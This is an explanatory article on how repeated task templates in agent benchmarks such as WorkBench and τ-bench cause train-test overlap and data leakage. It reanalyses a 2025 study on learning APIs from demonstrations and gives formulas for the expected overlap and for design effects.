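# Repeated task formats in agent benchmarks: data leakage and train-test similarity

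## Templates, demonstrations and data leakage: the background

An AI agent is a language model that completes a task by taking actions in software one step at a time, for example searching a calendar, reading the result, then deleting a meeting. Researchers compare agents on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks with automatic scoring. Writing hundreds of tasks by hand is slow, so many benchmark makers write a few sentence templates with blanks, such as "Cancel all future meetings with {name}", and use a program to fill them in. If someone splits these tasks at random into a training set and a test set, most test tasks have a near-copy in the training set. An agent that receives worked examples from the training set can then pass by adapting the near-copy, so its score may overstate how well it would do on new kinds of tasks.

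### Agents, tasks and success rates

Agents act through APIs. An API is a set of functions that a program or an agent can call, such as `send_email` or `cancel_order`. People also use "API" for a single function, and many papers write "tool" instead. The model reads the task and descriptions of the functions, writes one call with its arguments, receives the software's output, and then chooses the next call or stops. A surrounding program passes the calls and outputs between the model and the software. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026) notes that a test of "an agent" is a test of that program and the model together.

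A benchmark task consists of an instruction, a starting state of the software and a rule that an automatic checker uses to decide whether the agent succeeded. *WorkBench* (Styles, Miller and colleagues, 2024) simulates an office with five databases (calendar, email, web analytics, customer records and projects) and 26 functions that read or change them. Its checker compares the final databases with the correct ones, regardless of the steps the agent took. An agent therefore passes if it looks for a project board called "Front End", reads in the error message that the name is "Front end", and tries again, but it fails if it cancels the right meeting and also emails the wrong colleague. Similarly, in Anthropic's example of a flight-booking agent, success depends on whether the reservation exists in the database, not on whether the agent says it has booked the flight.

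The success rate is the share of test tasks that the checker counts as completed. Because a model's output varies from run to run, evaluators often run the agent on each task several times. With N tasks and k attempts at each, the success rate is the number of passed attempts divided by N × k. This average is a poor measure of consistency. An agent that passes a task 75% of the time has only about a 42% chance of passing three attempts in a row (0.75³), but about a 98% chance of passing at least one of the three (1 − 0.25³).

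On some benchmarks, a program that does nothing can score above zero. In WorkBench, 122 of the 690 tasks require no change to the databases, for instance because the user wants to cancel meetings on a day that has none, so such a program would score about 18%. GPT-4, the best of the five models that Styles and colleagues tested in 2024, scored 43% overall and 36% on the tasks that needed at least one action.

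### One template and two instances

A template is a task pattern with blanks, and an instance is one concrete task made from it. For example, filling the blank in "Cancel all future meetings with {name}" with Carlos or Yuki produces two instances of the same template. Styles and colleagues wrote this WorkBench template in three wordings, one of which is "{name} is leaving the company. Can you cancel all future meetings with them?" All three call for the same actions, so it makes sense to count them as one template. Because instances of a template can differ in both names and wording, a search for identical sentences would miss many near-copies.

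The clock in WorkBench stands at midnight on 30 November 2023. Either instance takes two functions, `search_events` and `delete_event`, and the calls would look like this (with made-up event numbers):

| | Carlos | Yuki |
|---|---|---|
| Find the meetings | `search_events(query="carlos", time_min="2023-11-30 00:00:00")` | `search_events(query="yuki", time_min="2023-11-30 00:00:00")` |
| Delete each one | `delete_event(event_id="00000101")` and so on | `delete_event(event_id="00000214")` and so on |
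| Check for more | Search again until nothing comes back | Search again until nothing comes back |

The columns match except for the name and the event numbers. A trajectory is the full record of such a run, including the agent's actions and what the software returned.

Agents tended to go wrong at the bottom row. `search_events` returns at most five events, and Styles and colleagues saw the GPT-4 agent delete some of the meetings and stop while others were still in the calendar. A Carlos trajectory that includes the repeated search shows how to avoid this mistake. An agent that reads it before starting on Yuki could succeed without working out from the documentation that a search returning five events may have missed others.

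Some near-copies are harder than others. If Carlos had only three meetings left, the trajectory for his task might contain no second search, and an agent that imitated it would fail if Yuki had eight. In WorkBench, the GPT-4 agent completed between 10% and 90% of the instances of most templates, so success often depended on the values in the blanks or the wording.

### Demonstrations and in-context learning

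A demonstration is a worked example in the agent's prompt, the text that the model reads before it acts. It may be a whole trajectory or a single call with its context. Patel, Jagmohan and Vempaty (2025), in *Learning API Functionality from Demonstrations for Tool-based Agents*, use the single-call form, which consists of the task, the agent's earlier calls and the next call. In the running example, that would be the Carlos instruction, the search and one `delete_event` call. A whole trajectory shows more but takes up far more room. *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Language Model Agents* (2025) estimates that each additional trajectory adds roughly 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), and describes an alternative that uses fewer tokens by giving the agent short, relevant snippets at every step.

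Demonstrations work through in-context learning, in which examples in the prompt change what the model does without changing its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The idea became prominent with *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3. Its experiments compared the model's answers with no demonstrations, with one, and with as many as would fit in the prompt, typically 10 to 100. As model size increased, accuracy rose faster with many demonstrations than with none. A textbook, *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), describes such examples as a pattern that maps some inputs to the corresponding outputs, and swapping one name for another, such as "carlos" for "yuki", is a very simple pattern of this kind.

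Because in-context learning does not change the model, evaluators can remove the demonstrations and measure what they contributed. For a prompted agent, the "training set" is the pool of solved tasks that supplies its demonstrations, even though no training takes place. Some agents instead consult an experience memory, a store of past trajectories or of lessons drawn from them. Other researchers fine-tune the model on the solved tasks, which changes its weights. With each method, the split between training and test tasks determines how closely a test task resembles something already available to the agent.

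### Degrees of novelty

How much a success means depends on the distance between the test task and the training set. Suppose the training set holds only the Carlos task and its trajectory. Test tasks can then differ from it by increasing amounts:

| Degree of novelty | Test task | What success shows |
|---|---|---|
| Same task | Cancel all future meetings with Carlos | The agent can repeat a solution it has on record |
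| Same template, new values | Cancel all future meetings with Yuki | It can tell which parts of a solution vary, and replace them |
| New template, same APIs | Cancel my meetings on Friday before 10:30 | It can put familiar functions to a use that no example covers |
| New APIs or apps | Delete my last email from Chenwei | It can work out unfamiliar functions from documentation or by trying them |

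These degrees describe a relation between a task and a training set, so a task's degree can change when the training set does. If the Carlos task and every other instance of its template were removed from the training set, the Yuki task would become a new template. Tasks in the same row can also differ in their distance from the training set. The Friday request is still a search followed by deletions, whereas a request to delete the shorter of each pair of overlapping meetings would use the same two functions with a rather different plan.

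For benchmarks built from templates, the important distinction is between tasks that put new values into a familiar template and tasks that use a new template. When only the values are new, an agent that understands what `delete_event` does and an agent that merely substitutes names will both pass, so the success rate does not distinguish them. The usual schemes for describing novelty do not make this distinction clearly. *ToolLLM* (2023), which introduced ToolBench, a large benchmark of real-world APIs, distinguishes unseen instructions for known tools, unseen tools from known categories, and unseen tools from new categories. *GenTool* (He, Neville and colleagues, 2025) classifies tasks by whether the query is seen or unseen and whether the tool is seen or unseen, and it counts a query as seen only if the identical query is in the training set. The Yuki task is unseen by either definition.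 The survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) sorts methods by whether researchers tested them in-distribution (on data like the training data) or on unseen tasks, tools or environments. Its in-distribution category probably comes closest to "same template, new values", but it does not refer to templates.

Benchmark labels such as "unseen tool" can be wrong. StableToolBench, which is derived from ToolBench, keeps ToolBench's test groups for unseen tools. In *STUN-Bench*, Chakraborty, Trieu and Gupta (2026) compared those groups with the pool of ToolBench instructions that many methods learn from. The pool contained all 765 StableToolBench test queries word for word, apart from differences in capitalization and spacing. After those queries were removed, the pool still contained other queries, marked with the correct tool, for every tool tested in the single-tool "unseen" groups. These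 groups therefore do not test new APIs for a method that draws on the raw pool.

### Data leakage and template overlap

Data leakage occurs when information in the training data makes a test score overstate the ability the test should measure. In *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) define it more statistically as a spurious relationship between a model's inputs and its prediction target that arises from how researchers collected, sampled or processed the data. The relationship does not hold in the wider population they want to describe, so the test usually overstates the model's performance. In their survey, Kapoor and Narayanan found leakage in 17 scientific fields, affecting 294 papers.

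They sort leakage into eight types under three headings:

- Training and test data lack a clean separation. There may be no test set at all; researchers may have processed the data, or picked the input variables, using both sets together; or duplicates may sit on both sides.
- The model uses an input it should not have. One study predicted high blood pressure partly from whether patients took drugs for high blood pressure.
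- The test set does not represent the cases that the claim is about. It may contain data from before the training period, its samples may depend on the training samples, or its selection may be biased.

Repeated templates are a form of dependence between training and test samples. Kapoor and Narayanan's example of such dependence is a study of tissue images that had different observations of the same patient in both sets. The study therefore measured performance on patients already seen in training, although it made a claim about new ones. The problem is much the same when templates take the place of patients and task instances take the place of images. The Yuki task is not a duplicate of the Carlos task, but both come from the same template, so success on one is informative about success on the other. In their 2025 paper on learning from demonstrations, Patel and colleagues suspected this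 kind of leakage in tool-use benchmarks but did not test for it.

Under the taxonomy, dependence between training and test data is not leakage if the claim itself concerns data with the same dependence. The Yuki task is therefore a fair test of whether an agent that has handled one colleague's departure can handle the next one, but not of whether it can handle calendar work in general. Kapoor and Narayanan were also writing about scientific claims that rest on a model's predictions, such as forecasts of civil war, and they excluded research on machine-learning methods. Applying their taxonomy to agent benchmarks extends it by analogy, though I think the analogy is reasonable because the dependence has the same form.

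An evaluator can deal with dependence by splitting the data by group, so that all images of a patient land on the same side. The equivalent for agents is a template-level split, which puts all instances of a template on the same side. An instance-level split separates individual tasks but lets both sets use the same templates. Template overlap is the share of test tasks whose template also appears in the training set. If 45 of 50 test tasks share a template with a training task, the overlap is 90%; a template-level split brings it to zero. High overlap gives an agent the opportunity to benefit from the training set, but an agent that never draws on that set gains nothing from it. Test tasks can also resemble training tasks when overlap is zero. "Cancel my next meeting with {name}" and "Cancel all future meetings with {name}" are different templates, but a trajectory for one would still help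 with the other.

Template overlap comes from how evaluators split a benchmark's own tasks. Pretraining contamination, a better-known problem, occurs when test data appears in the text a model first learned from, and no new split can remove it. Chakraborty and colleagues note that the tools they hold out are absent from the agents' shared experience, but that a model's pretraining data may still have included them.

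Search-time contamination happens when an agent with web access finds the test questions and their answers online during the test. Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Time Data Contamination*, found this for about 3% of questions on three common benchmarks. CAISI, the AI testing centre at the US standards agency NIST, points out that it can affect even a benchmark newer than the model. A closed simulation such as WorkBench, where the agent can reach only five databases, prevents web searches but not template overlap.

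## The 2025 study that suspected leakage in three tool-use benchmarks

Patel and colleagues asked whether an agent can learn what an API does from records of past calls, since documentation is often outdated, private or missing. In some of their experiments, raw examples worked better than anything else they gave the agent, including the correct documentation. Repeated task formats were not the focus of the study, but in a few sentences late in the paper they suggested that similar training and test tasks might explain this result. Several of the study's other results are relevant to that suggestion.

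### The benchmarks and the demonstrations

The study used three benchmarks whose tasks each need several tool calls. WorkBench is the simulated office from the previous section. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2025) tests agents in conversation with a language model that plays the customer. It gives the agent functions and a policy to follow, then compares the final database with the correct one. Patel and colleagues used its retail tasks, which include cancelling orders, changing addresses and checking order status (leaderboard page, *TAU-bench Retail*). CRMArena covers customer-relationship records, with functions that can, for example, find the employee with the fewest support cases.

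| Benchmark | Functions with demonstrations | Demonstrations per function | Average number of test tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| WorkBench | 22 | 2 to 175 | 55 |
| τ-bench retail | 14 | 12 to 871 | 77.6 |
| CRMArena | 24 | 32 to 421 | 183 |

The demonstrations came from recorded runs of agents that had the original documentation. For WorkBench, Patel and colleagues used the successful runs of the GPT-4 agent that Styles and colleagues had published. They could not use WorkBench's answer key because it lists only the calls that change a database, not the searches that come before them. A successful run can still contain unnecessary calls, so some of these "expert" demonstrations were flawed.

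Each demonstration covers a single call. In one, the user wants to answer Yuki's last email about "Update on Client Appreciation Gala". The earlier step is a call to `search_emails`, and the demonstrated call is `reply_email`, with the email's number and the reply text.

### Four ways to describe an API

Patel and colleagues compared four kinds of information that an agent could receive about each function:

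- Direct demonstrations: N randomly chosen demonstrations, placed in the prompt as they are.
- Generated documents: a description of the function that a language model wrote from the same N demonstrations.
- Generated documents with example calls: the same description, followed by the N calls without their tasks or earlier steps.
- Original documentation: the benchmark's own descriptions, as a baseline.

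They state the problem as an optimization. If D is the set of demonstrations and I is a method that turns D into text for the agent, the aim is to find the I that maximizes

J(I) = Σ over tasks g of E[reward on g, given I(D)],

where the reward is 1 if the agent leaves the software in the correct state and 0 otherwise. J rises whether I(D) explains how a function works or happens to contain a near-copy of g.

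The main comparison used three OpenAI models, o3-mini, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o. Each model both wrote the documents and acted as the agent. The study also included Gemma and Mistral models. Patel and colleagues ran every experiment three times with different random seeds and reported the average success rate.

### How the split worked

A single task can produce demonstrations of several functions. If the researchers had split the demonstrations at random, pieces of the same task would have landed on both sides, which they recognized as data leakage. They also wanted every function in the test tasks to appear in training. Their algorithm therefore goes through the functions one at a time:

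1. Take a function and list all tasks that have a demonstration of it.
2. Leave any task that an earlier function has already placed in the training or test set where it is.
3. Put a random 70% of the remaining tasks in the training set and 30% in the test set.
4. Put each demonstration on the same side as its task, and move to the next function.

Suppose the algorithm starts with `delete_event`, and its list includes the task of cancelling all future meetings with Carlos and the task of cancelling all future meetings with Yuki. If the random draw sends the Carlos task to training and the Yuki task to test, they stay in those sets when the algorithm reaches `search_events`. All their demonstrations go with them, so no Yuki demonstration can reach the training set, and the algorithm does separate tasks.

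The split is instance-level and does not separate templates, because no step compares the wording or plan of two tasks. It also spreads each function's tasks across the training and test sets, so both sets use the same APIs. A template's instances mostly use the same functions, so they are likely to end up in both sets too. If the Yuki task is in the test set, the Carlos task has roughly a 70% chance of being in the training set, and every further instance of the template adds another chance of a near-copy there.

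### Results with five demonstrations per function

The success rates below are percentages, with five demonstrations for each function:

| Benchmark | Information given | o3-mini | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WorkBench | Direct demonstrations | 41.5 | 50.7 | 17.8 |
| | Generated documents | 28.9 | 32.4 | 15.0 |
| | Generated documents with calls | 32.6 | 40.4 | 16.0 |
| | Original documentation | 24.2 | 17.2 | 17.3 |
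| τ-bench retail | Direct demonstrations | 48.5 | 42.1 | 54.6 |
| | Generated documents | 10.4 | 35.3 | 27.7 |
| | Generated documents with calls | 41.0 | 56.6 | 58.2 |
| | Original documentation | 78.6 | 69.1 | 86.3 |
| CRMArena | Direct demonstrations | 69.2 | 12.0 | 66.3 |
| | Generated documents | 52.3 | 0.0 | 8.2 |
| | Generated documents with calls | 60.5 | 7.5 | 54.1 |
| | Original documentation | 72.1 | 29.3 | 84.5 |

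On WorkBench, the benefit of direct demonstrations varied surprisingly between models. Direct demonstrations beat the original documentation by 17 points with o3-mini and by 33 with GPT-4o-mini, but with GPT-4o the difference was half a point. All three models used the same random seeds, so template overlap alone cannot explain why the gain was so large for one model and absent for another.

On τ-bench and CRMArena, every model scored highest with the original documentation, beating the next-best method by 3 to 30 points. Repeated formats may also have helped the agents on these benchmarks, but not enough to make up for the missing documentation.

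Small differences in the table are weak evidence. Fifty-five tasks in three trials make 165 attempts. Even if those attempts were independent, the 95% margin of error on a difference between two methods with success rates around 40% would be about 11 points. The 17-point gap on WorkBench exceeds this, but the 9-point gap between direct demonstrations and generated documents with calls does not. Running both methods on the same tasks makes the comparison somewhat more precise, but it is less precise because tasks within a template are similar.

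### What happened with more demonstrations

Patel and colleagues repeated the comparison with 15, 25 and 35 demonstrations per function. On τ-bench and CRMArena, every direct-demonstration score at 25 and 35 was zero, as were most of those at 15, mainly because the prompts exceeded the context window, the maximum amount of text that a model can process at once. With 14 functions and 35 demonstrations for each, a prompt could contain up to 490 demonstrations, and those from τ-bench included conversation with the customer. The researchers cut this history to the last three messages, but most of the prompts were still too long, so the zeros do not show that agents learn less from more examples.

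WorkBench demonstrations are shorter, and its results allow a rough check of the suspected leakage. Each agent saw a random sample of the training demonstrations, so a larger sample was more likely to contain a near-copy of the test task. For example, `delete_event` has 118 demonstrations, of which about 83 would be in the training set. Suppose seven of those came from the test task's template. A random sample of five would include at least one of them 36% of the time, and a sample of 35 would do so 98% of the time. If near-copies were the main source of success, scores should have climbed steeply as the sample size increased.

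Scores did not rise as direct demonstrations were added. As the number rose from 5 to 35, o3-mini scored 41.5%, 39.2%, 38.0% and 40.3%. GPT-4o-mini fell from 50.7% to 34.2% at 15 demonstrations and recovered only to 40.1% at 35. This is evidence against a large effect of near-copies, but it is not conclusive, because longer prompts may have hurt the agents at the same time. *Learning API Functionality from In-Context Demonstrations for Tool-based Agents*, a blog post on the study from Emergence AI, where Patel was an intern, attributes the drop to prompt length, but only as a hypothesis.

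The other methods also had problems with larger numbers of demonstrations. Documents written from many demonstrations more often described the time limits in calendar searches as required and included an instruction to add a time zone, which caused an error. Agents given long lists of example calls tended to repeat the same call.

### Learning from practice

In a further experiment, Patel and colleagues let an o3-mini agent practise on the training tasks before the test. A second language model reviewed each call for needless repetition, wrong parameters and wrong order. The agent then received either the practice records along with the demonstrations, documents that a model had updated or rewritten using the records, or the generated documents with guidelines in which a model summarised the records and reviews.

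The table gives success rates in percent. Where there are two numbers, the first is the agent's rate after practice with direct demonstrations, and the second is its rate after practice with generated documents.

| Information at test time | WorkBench | τ-bench retail |
|---|---|---|
| Direct demonstrations, no practice | 44.1 | 47 |
| Generated documents, no practice | 30.1 | 9 |
| Generated documents with calls, no practice | 34.7 | 41 |
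| Original documentation, no practice | 33.3 | 78 |
| Demonstrations and practice records | 44.7 / 32.1 | 45 / 44 |
| Updated documents | 29.2 / 28.9 | 9 / 9 |
| Rewritten documents | 30.3 / 28.5 | 6 / 10 |
| Generated documents and guidelines | 42.5 / 38.9 | 10 / 9 |

The test sets here were larger, with 167 tasks for WorkBench and 83 for τ-bench, so the scores differ somewhat from those in the first comparison. The WorkBench set probably grew because this experiment needed only five training demonstrations per function instead of 35.

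Practice added almost nothing to direct demonstrations. On WorkBench, however, adding guidelines to generated documents raised the score from 30.1% to as much as 42.5%, close to the 44.1% for direct demonstrations. An agent with guidelines had no worked examples in its prompt to adapt. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete Kerry Moore from the customer records. The agent with only generated documents entered her name where the function needs a customer number, whereas the guidelines included advice not to delete a customer without a valid number. That advice is about the function, so it would help with any task that deletes a customer. Still, a model wrote the guidelines after seeing practice on the training tasks, so they could also contain advice that suits a repeated template unusually well.

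### The leakage remark

Direct demonstrations and practice records did better than summaries. Patel and colleagues write that this "can be attributed to data leakage", because each benchmark repeats task formats such as sending emails, cancelling orders or looking up cases. They would like to see the same methods tried on "distinctive tasks that use the same APIs".

The study did not test the claim. It did not split training and test tasks by template, count how many test tasks shared a format with training tasks, or compare success on tasks with and without a near-copy in the prompt. The advantage it tried to explain was also less uniform than it suggests. On τ-bench, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o did better with generated documents and bare calls than with full demonstrations.

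Emergence AI is more cautious in its post and attributes only "part of this success" to leakage. It gives the example of a training task to send an email to Nadia and a test task to send one to Dev. This example illustrates the kind of similarity the researchers meant, but it doesn't show how often such pairs occurred or how much they helped.

### Another explanation: lost parameter formats

Demonstrations might also have performed better because they preserve details that generated documents lose. A recorded call shows the correct format for a date, name or order number. A model that summarizes the call can leave the format out or get it wrong, and an agent that follows the summary will fail even on a task unlike any in the training set.

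τ-bench offers a striking case. Seven of its 14 functions take an order number, which must begin with "#". If an agent leaves the sign out, the software replies that it cannot find the order, and the agent has no hint that the format is wrong. Patel and colleagues found that none of the generated documents mentioned the sign. The model that reviewed the practice runs marked some correct calls as wrong, and in two trials the resulting guidelines told the agent to remove the "#".

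The researchers then added an instruction that the "#" is compulsory, with a correct and an incorrect example, to the guidelines for every function that takes an order number. Average success rose from 10% to 49%, compared with 47% for direct demonstrations on the same benchmark. Adding a single fact about a format therefore closed the gap between guidelines and demonstrations, without putting a near-copy of any test task in the prompt.

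The generated documents with example calls provide a second, partial test. Bare calls keep the formats but omit the task and the earlier steps, which an agent would need to recognize and follow a near-copy. The first column of numbers below gives the change in success, in percentage points, from adding bare calls to generated documents. The last column gives the further change from replacing both with full demonstrations.

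| Benchmark | Model | Adding bare calls | Switching to full demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| WorkBench | o3-mini | +3.7 | +9.0 |
| | GPT-4o-mini | +8.0 | +10.3 |
| | GPT-4o | +1.0 | +1.8 |
| τ-bench retail | o3-mini | +30.5 | +7.5 |
| | GPT-4o-mini | +21.3 | −14.5 |
| | GPT-4o | +30.5 | −3.6 |
| CRMArena | o3-mini | +8.2 | +8.8 |
| | GPT-4o-mini | +7.5 | +4.5 |
| | GPT-4o | +45.9 | +12.2 |

On τ-bench, bare calls account for most or all of the advantage of demonstrations over generated documents, as one would expect if formats were the main problem. On WorkBench, more than half of the advantage appears only when the agent also sees the tasks and earlier steps. That is consistent with leakage, but also with more ordinary learning, such as learning to search for an email before replying to it. The comparison is also weakened because the agent with bare calls still had the generated document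 in its prompt, and any errors in that document could have hurt its performance.

Formats also don't explain why demonstrations beat the original documentation on WorkBench, unless that documentation was unclear about the formats. Leakage therefore remains most plausible on WorkBench and least plausible on τ-bench. The flat scores with more demonstrations and the success of the guidelines suggest that, even on WorkBench, near-copies probably don't fully explain the gains from demonstrations.

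### The experiment that would separate the two

To tell the explanations apart, a researcher would need to vary the near-copies and the format information independently. The test tasks should stay the same, while the demonstrations come from one of two pools. The overlapping pool would contain other instances of the test tasks' templates. The clean pool would replace those with tasks from different templates that use the same functions. Both pools should supply the same number of demonstrations per function, at similar length, so that prompt size does not affect the comparison.

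For each pool, the agent would run once with direct demonstrations and once with generated documents whose parameter formats a person has checked and corrected. The two explanations lead to different expectations:

| Comparison | If near-copies cause the advantage | If formats cause the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Direct demonstrations, overlapping pool against clean pool | Success falls sharply in the clean pool | Success hardly changes |
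| Corrected documents against direct demonstrations, overlapping pool | Documents stay well behind | Documents catch up |

Both causes may well contribute, so the researcher should estimate the size of the leakage effect instead of trying to choose one cause. One measure is the drop in success with direct demonstrations when the near-copies are removed, minus the drop with corrected documents. With made-up numbers, if demonstrations fall from 42% to 33% and corrected documents from 38% to 36%, the estimate is 9 − 2 = 7 percentage points. The subtraction removes any general loss from having a less relevant pool. The original documentation can serve as a check on the test, since it does not draw on either pool and its score should stay the same apart from random variation.

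A 7-point effect would be hard to detect with 55 tasks and three trials. The experiment would need many more templates, and the analysis should group tasks by template, because ten instances of one template provide less information than ten unrelated tasks.

An easier first step would be to reanalyse the existing runs, if the prompts are still available. Patel and colleagues sampled demonstrations at random, so some test tasks had a near-copy in the prompt and others from the same template did not. Comparing success between these two groups, within each template and at the same number of demonstrations, would directly estimate how much a near-copy helped.

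### Later versions and follow-up work

The published version of *Learning API Functionality from In-Context Demonstrations for Tool-based Agents* (Patel, Jagmohan and Vempaty, November 2025) extended the experiments from five models to six. Its abstract still presents learning from demonstrations as difficult even for leading models and does not mention leakage. No one appears to have published a rerun of the study with a template-level split.

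Patel's next paper, *Dynamic Tool Dependency Retrieval for Lightweight Function Calling* (Patel, Belli and colleagues, 2025), describes a method that also learns from demonstrations. It predicts which functions an agent is likely to need next, given the request and the calls so far. On TinyAgent, a dataset of 39,874 plans built from only 17 functions, the best variant raised GPT-4o's accuracy at choosing the next function from 84.7% to 94.2%. Patel and colleagues again held out about 30% of the data for each function without separating templates, so the leakage question applies to these gains too. They report that one variant gets worse on tasks unlike its training data, and that all such methods fail when the test involves entirely new function names or dependencies between functions.

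*OpaqueToolsBench* (2026) introduces three environments with poorly documented functions. It also introduces a method in which agents repeatedly revise the documentation after observing what their calls do. An agent using this method can discover a missing "#" if the software's response gives it some clue.

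## How often test tasks share a template with training tasks: calculation and counts

Patel and colleagues did not count how many test tasks share a template with a training task, but an evaluator can estimate this number for a benchmark built from templates without reading the tasks. The number depends mainly on how many instances each template has and how large the test set is.

### The chance of a near-copy in the training set

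Suppose every template has m instances, and a random draw sends each task to the test set with probability q. A test task then has m − 1 siblings, meaning other instances of its template. It lacks a near-copy in the training set only if all of them also landed in the test set, which happens with probability q^(m−1). The expected template overlap is therefore

c = 1 − q^(m−1).

With ten instances per template and 30% of tasks in the test set, the chance that a test task has no sibling in training is 0.3⁹, or about 1 in 50,000. With three instances it is 0.3², or 9%. The table gives the expected overlap for other cases:

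| Instances per template | 20% in test set | 30% in test set | 50% in test set | 90% in test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 80% | 70% | 50% | 10% |
| 3 | 96% | 91% | 75% | 19% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 99.2% | 94% | 34% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 99.8% | 61% |

The formula treats the draws as independent. They aren't quite independent when the evaluator fixes the size of the test set in advance, as most do, but this makes almost no difference in a benchmark with hundreds of tasks. If templates differ in size, the evaluator can apply the formula to each template and average the results over tasks. One-off tasks never share a template with a training task, so a benchmark with many of them has less overlap than one would expect from its average template size.

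WorkBench has ten instances of each of its 69 templates. In a random 30% test set of 207 tasks, each task would share its template with about six training tasks, and the expected number of test tasks with no match in training is 0.004. Patel and colleagues had a smaller pool, because their demonstrations came only from tasks that the GPT-4 agent had completed. At a success rate of 43%, that is about 297 tasks, or roughly four per template, and the formula gives an overlap of 97%. The true figure was probably a little lower, because the successes were unevenly spread and the researchers assigned tasks function by function, but it was likely still around 90% or more.

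When a training task shares the test task's template, an agent that looks up the most similar past task will usually find it, but a few random demonstrations may not include it. The same overlap can therefore matter much more for retrieval than for random demonstrations.

### What overlap does to a reported score

The reported success rate S is a weighted average of two rates:

S = c·S_seen + (1 − c)·S_new,

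where S_seen is the success rate on test tasks whose template appears in the training set, and S_new is the rate on the rest. Subtracting S_new from both sides gives S − S_new = c(S_seen − S_new). If the overlap is 95% and the agent does 20 points better on seen templates, the reported score is 19 points above its score on new ones.

That difference is not necessarily all leakage, because seen templates may be easier. Comparing two methods on the same test set helps separate leakage from difficulty. The invented numbers below compare an agent that reads documentation and never uses the training set with an agent that receives demonstrations from it. The overlap is 95% in both cases, and all scores are percentages.

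| Invented case | Information given | Seen templates | New templates | Reported score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Documentation | 50 | 40 | 49.5 |
| | Demonstrations | 60 | 50 | 59.5 |
| B | Documentation | 42 | 40 | 41.9 |
| | Demonstrations | 60 | 40 | 59.0 |
| C | Documentation | 48 | 45 | 47.9 |
| | Demonstrations | 60 | 40 | 59.0 |

In case A, both agents do 10 points better on seen templates. The documentation agent cannot have learned from near-copies, so the seen templates must be easier. The demonstration agent leads by 10 points both in the reported scores and on new templates, so the comparison is sound even though both reported scores are inflated. In case B, the demonstration agent's reported lead is 17 points, but it has no advantage on new templates. In case C, the ranking by reported scores is wrong for new kinds of tasks.

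In general, the reported lead differs from the lead on new templates by c(g₁ − g₂), where g₁ and g₂ are how much better each method scores on seen templates than on new ones. High overlap therefore distorts a comparison only if one method gains more from seen templates than the other. This could well happen when one method uses the training set and the other doesn't. It is less likely when both learn from the same examples in similar ways, although one may still be better at copying.

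An ordinary random split usually has too few test tasks with new templates to estimate S_new accurately. With 207 test tasks and 95% overlap, only about ten tasks have new templates, and a 40% success rate on ten tasks has a 95% margin of error of about 30 points. A random split of WorkBench would almost certainly have no test tasks with new templates.

### The effective number of test tasks

Repeated templates also make scores less precise, even for an agent that never sees the training set. If an agent can handle one instance of a template, it can probably handle some of the others, so each further instance adds less information. Survey statisticians measure this loss with the design effect:

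design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

Here m is the number of instances per template in the test set, and ρ is the correlation between an agent's results on two instances of the same template. The effective number of tasks is the number of test tasks divided by the design effect. Every task counts fully when ρ is 0, while all instances of a template together count as one task when ρ is 1.

WorkBench provides some evidence about ρ. For each template, Styles and colleagues calculated the share of the ten instances that the GPT-4 agent completed. The share was 0% or 100% for only 15 of the 69 templates, so they concluded that tasks within a template are diverse enough to evaluate an agent. The result shows that ρ is well below 1.

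However, 15 is far more than expected if templates made no difference. If each task had an independent 43% chance of success, a template would produce ten successes or ten failures with a probability of 0.43¹⁰ + 0.57¹⁰, or about 0.4%, so on average fewer than one of the 69 templates would do so. A beta-binomial model, which lets the success rate vary from template to template, gives 14 or 15 such templates when ρ is about 0.35.

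With that rough estimate, the design effect for all of WorkBench is 1 + 9 × 0.35 = 4.15. Its 690 tasks give about as much information as 166 unrelated ones, and the 95% margin of error on GPT-4's score of 43% grows from 3.7 to 7.5 points. This calculation treats the 69 templates as a sample of the requests that office workers make. The margin would be smaller for an estimate limited to these templates. For a comparison of two agents on the same tasks, the relevant correlation is between differences in their results, and it could be higher or lower than 0.35.

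Splitting by template removes template overlap between training and test tasks, but the design effect makes the results less precise. A random test set of 207 WorkBench tasks contains about three instances of each template, so its design effect is 1.7 and its effective size is about 120. A test set of 21 whole templates has 210 tasks but an effective size of only about 50. Evaluators can offset this loss by writing more templates or repeating the experiment with different templates held out.

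### What the WorkBench result does and does not rebut

The variation within templates is good evidence against the objection that WorkBench is really 69 tasks repeated ten times, but it doesn't address the concern about leakage, because the GPT-4 agent had no trajectories from other WorkBench tasks. An instance it failed might have become easy if the prompt had included a trajectory from another instance of the same template. The agent has more room to improve this way on a template where it completes half the instances than on one where it completes them all.

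Some of the variation also has little to do with how hard the instances are. The agent had to write the keyword "ACTION" before each call, and forgetting to do so was its most frequent error. When Styles and colleagues let it retry up to five times after this mistake, its score rose from 43% to 49%. The agent could therefore pass one instance and fail a nearly identical one because it left out the keyword.

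Tasks from the same template also vary with the state of the databases. One template asks the agent to schedule a meeting if the user hasn't met a certain colleague in the last seven days. The agent needs to do nothing for Akira, because a meeting has taken place, but for another colleague it may have to find a free slot and create an event. GPT-4 completed 75% of the tasks that needed no action and 36% of the others. A near-copy in the training data can be harmful, because an agent that imitates the Akira trajectory will fail when a meeting is needed.

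At the other extreme, some instances barely differ. Styles and colleagues list five randomly sampled project-management tasks. Three of them ask the agent to move a colleague's tasks from review to completed. Two of those three name the same colleague, Luis, and differ only in that one starts with "can you". An instance-level split could put one of these two in the training set and the other in the test set, and the agent would then be tested on the same task it had trained on.

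### What repeats in each benchmark

WorkBench, WebArena, WorkArena and AndroidWorld are built from explicit templates. WebArena has browser tasks on sites such as a shop and a discussion forum, WorkArena has office tasks on the ServiceNow platform, and AndroidWorld has tasks in phone apps. ALFWorld, which simulates household chores in text, and ScienceWorld, which does the same for school science experiments, each repeat a few task types with different objects and surroundings. τ-bench has no explicit templates, but its simulated customers often make the same kinds of request.

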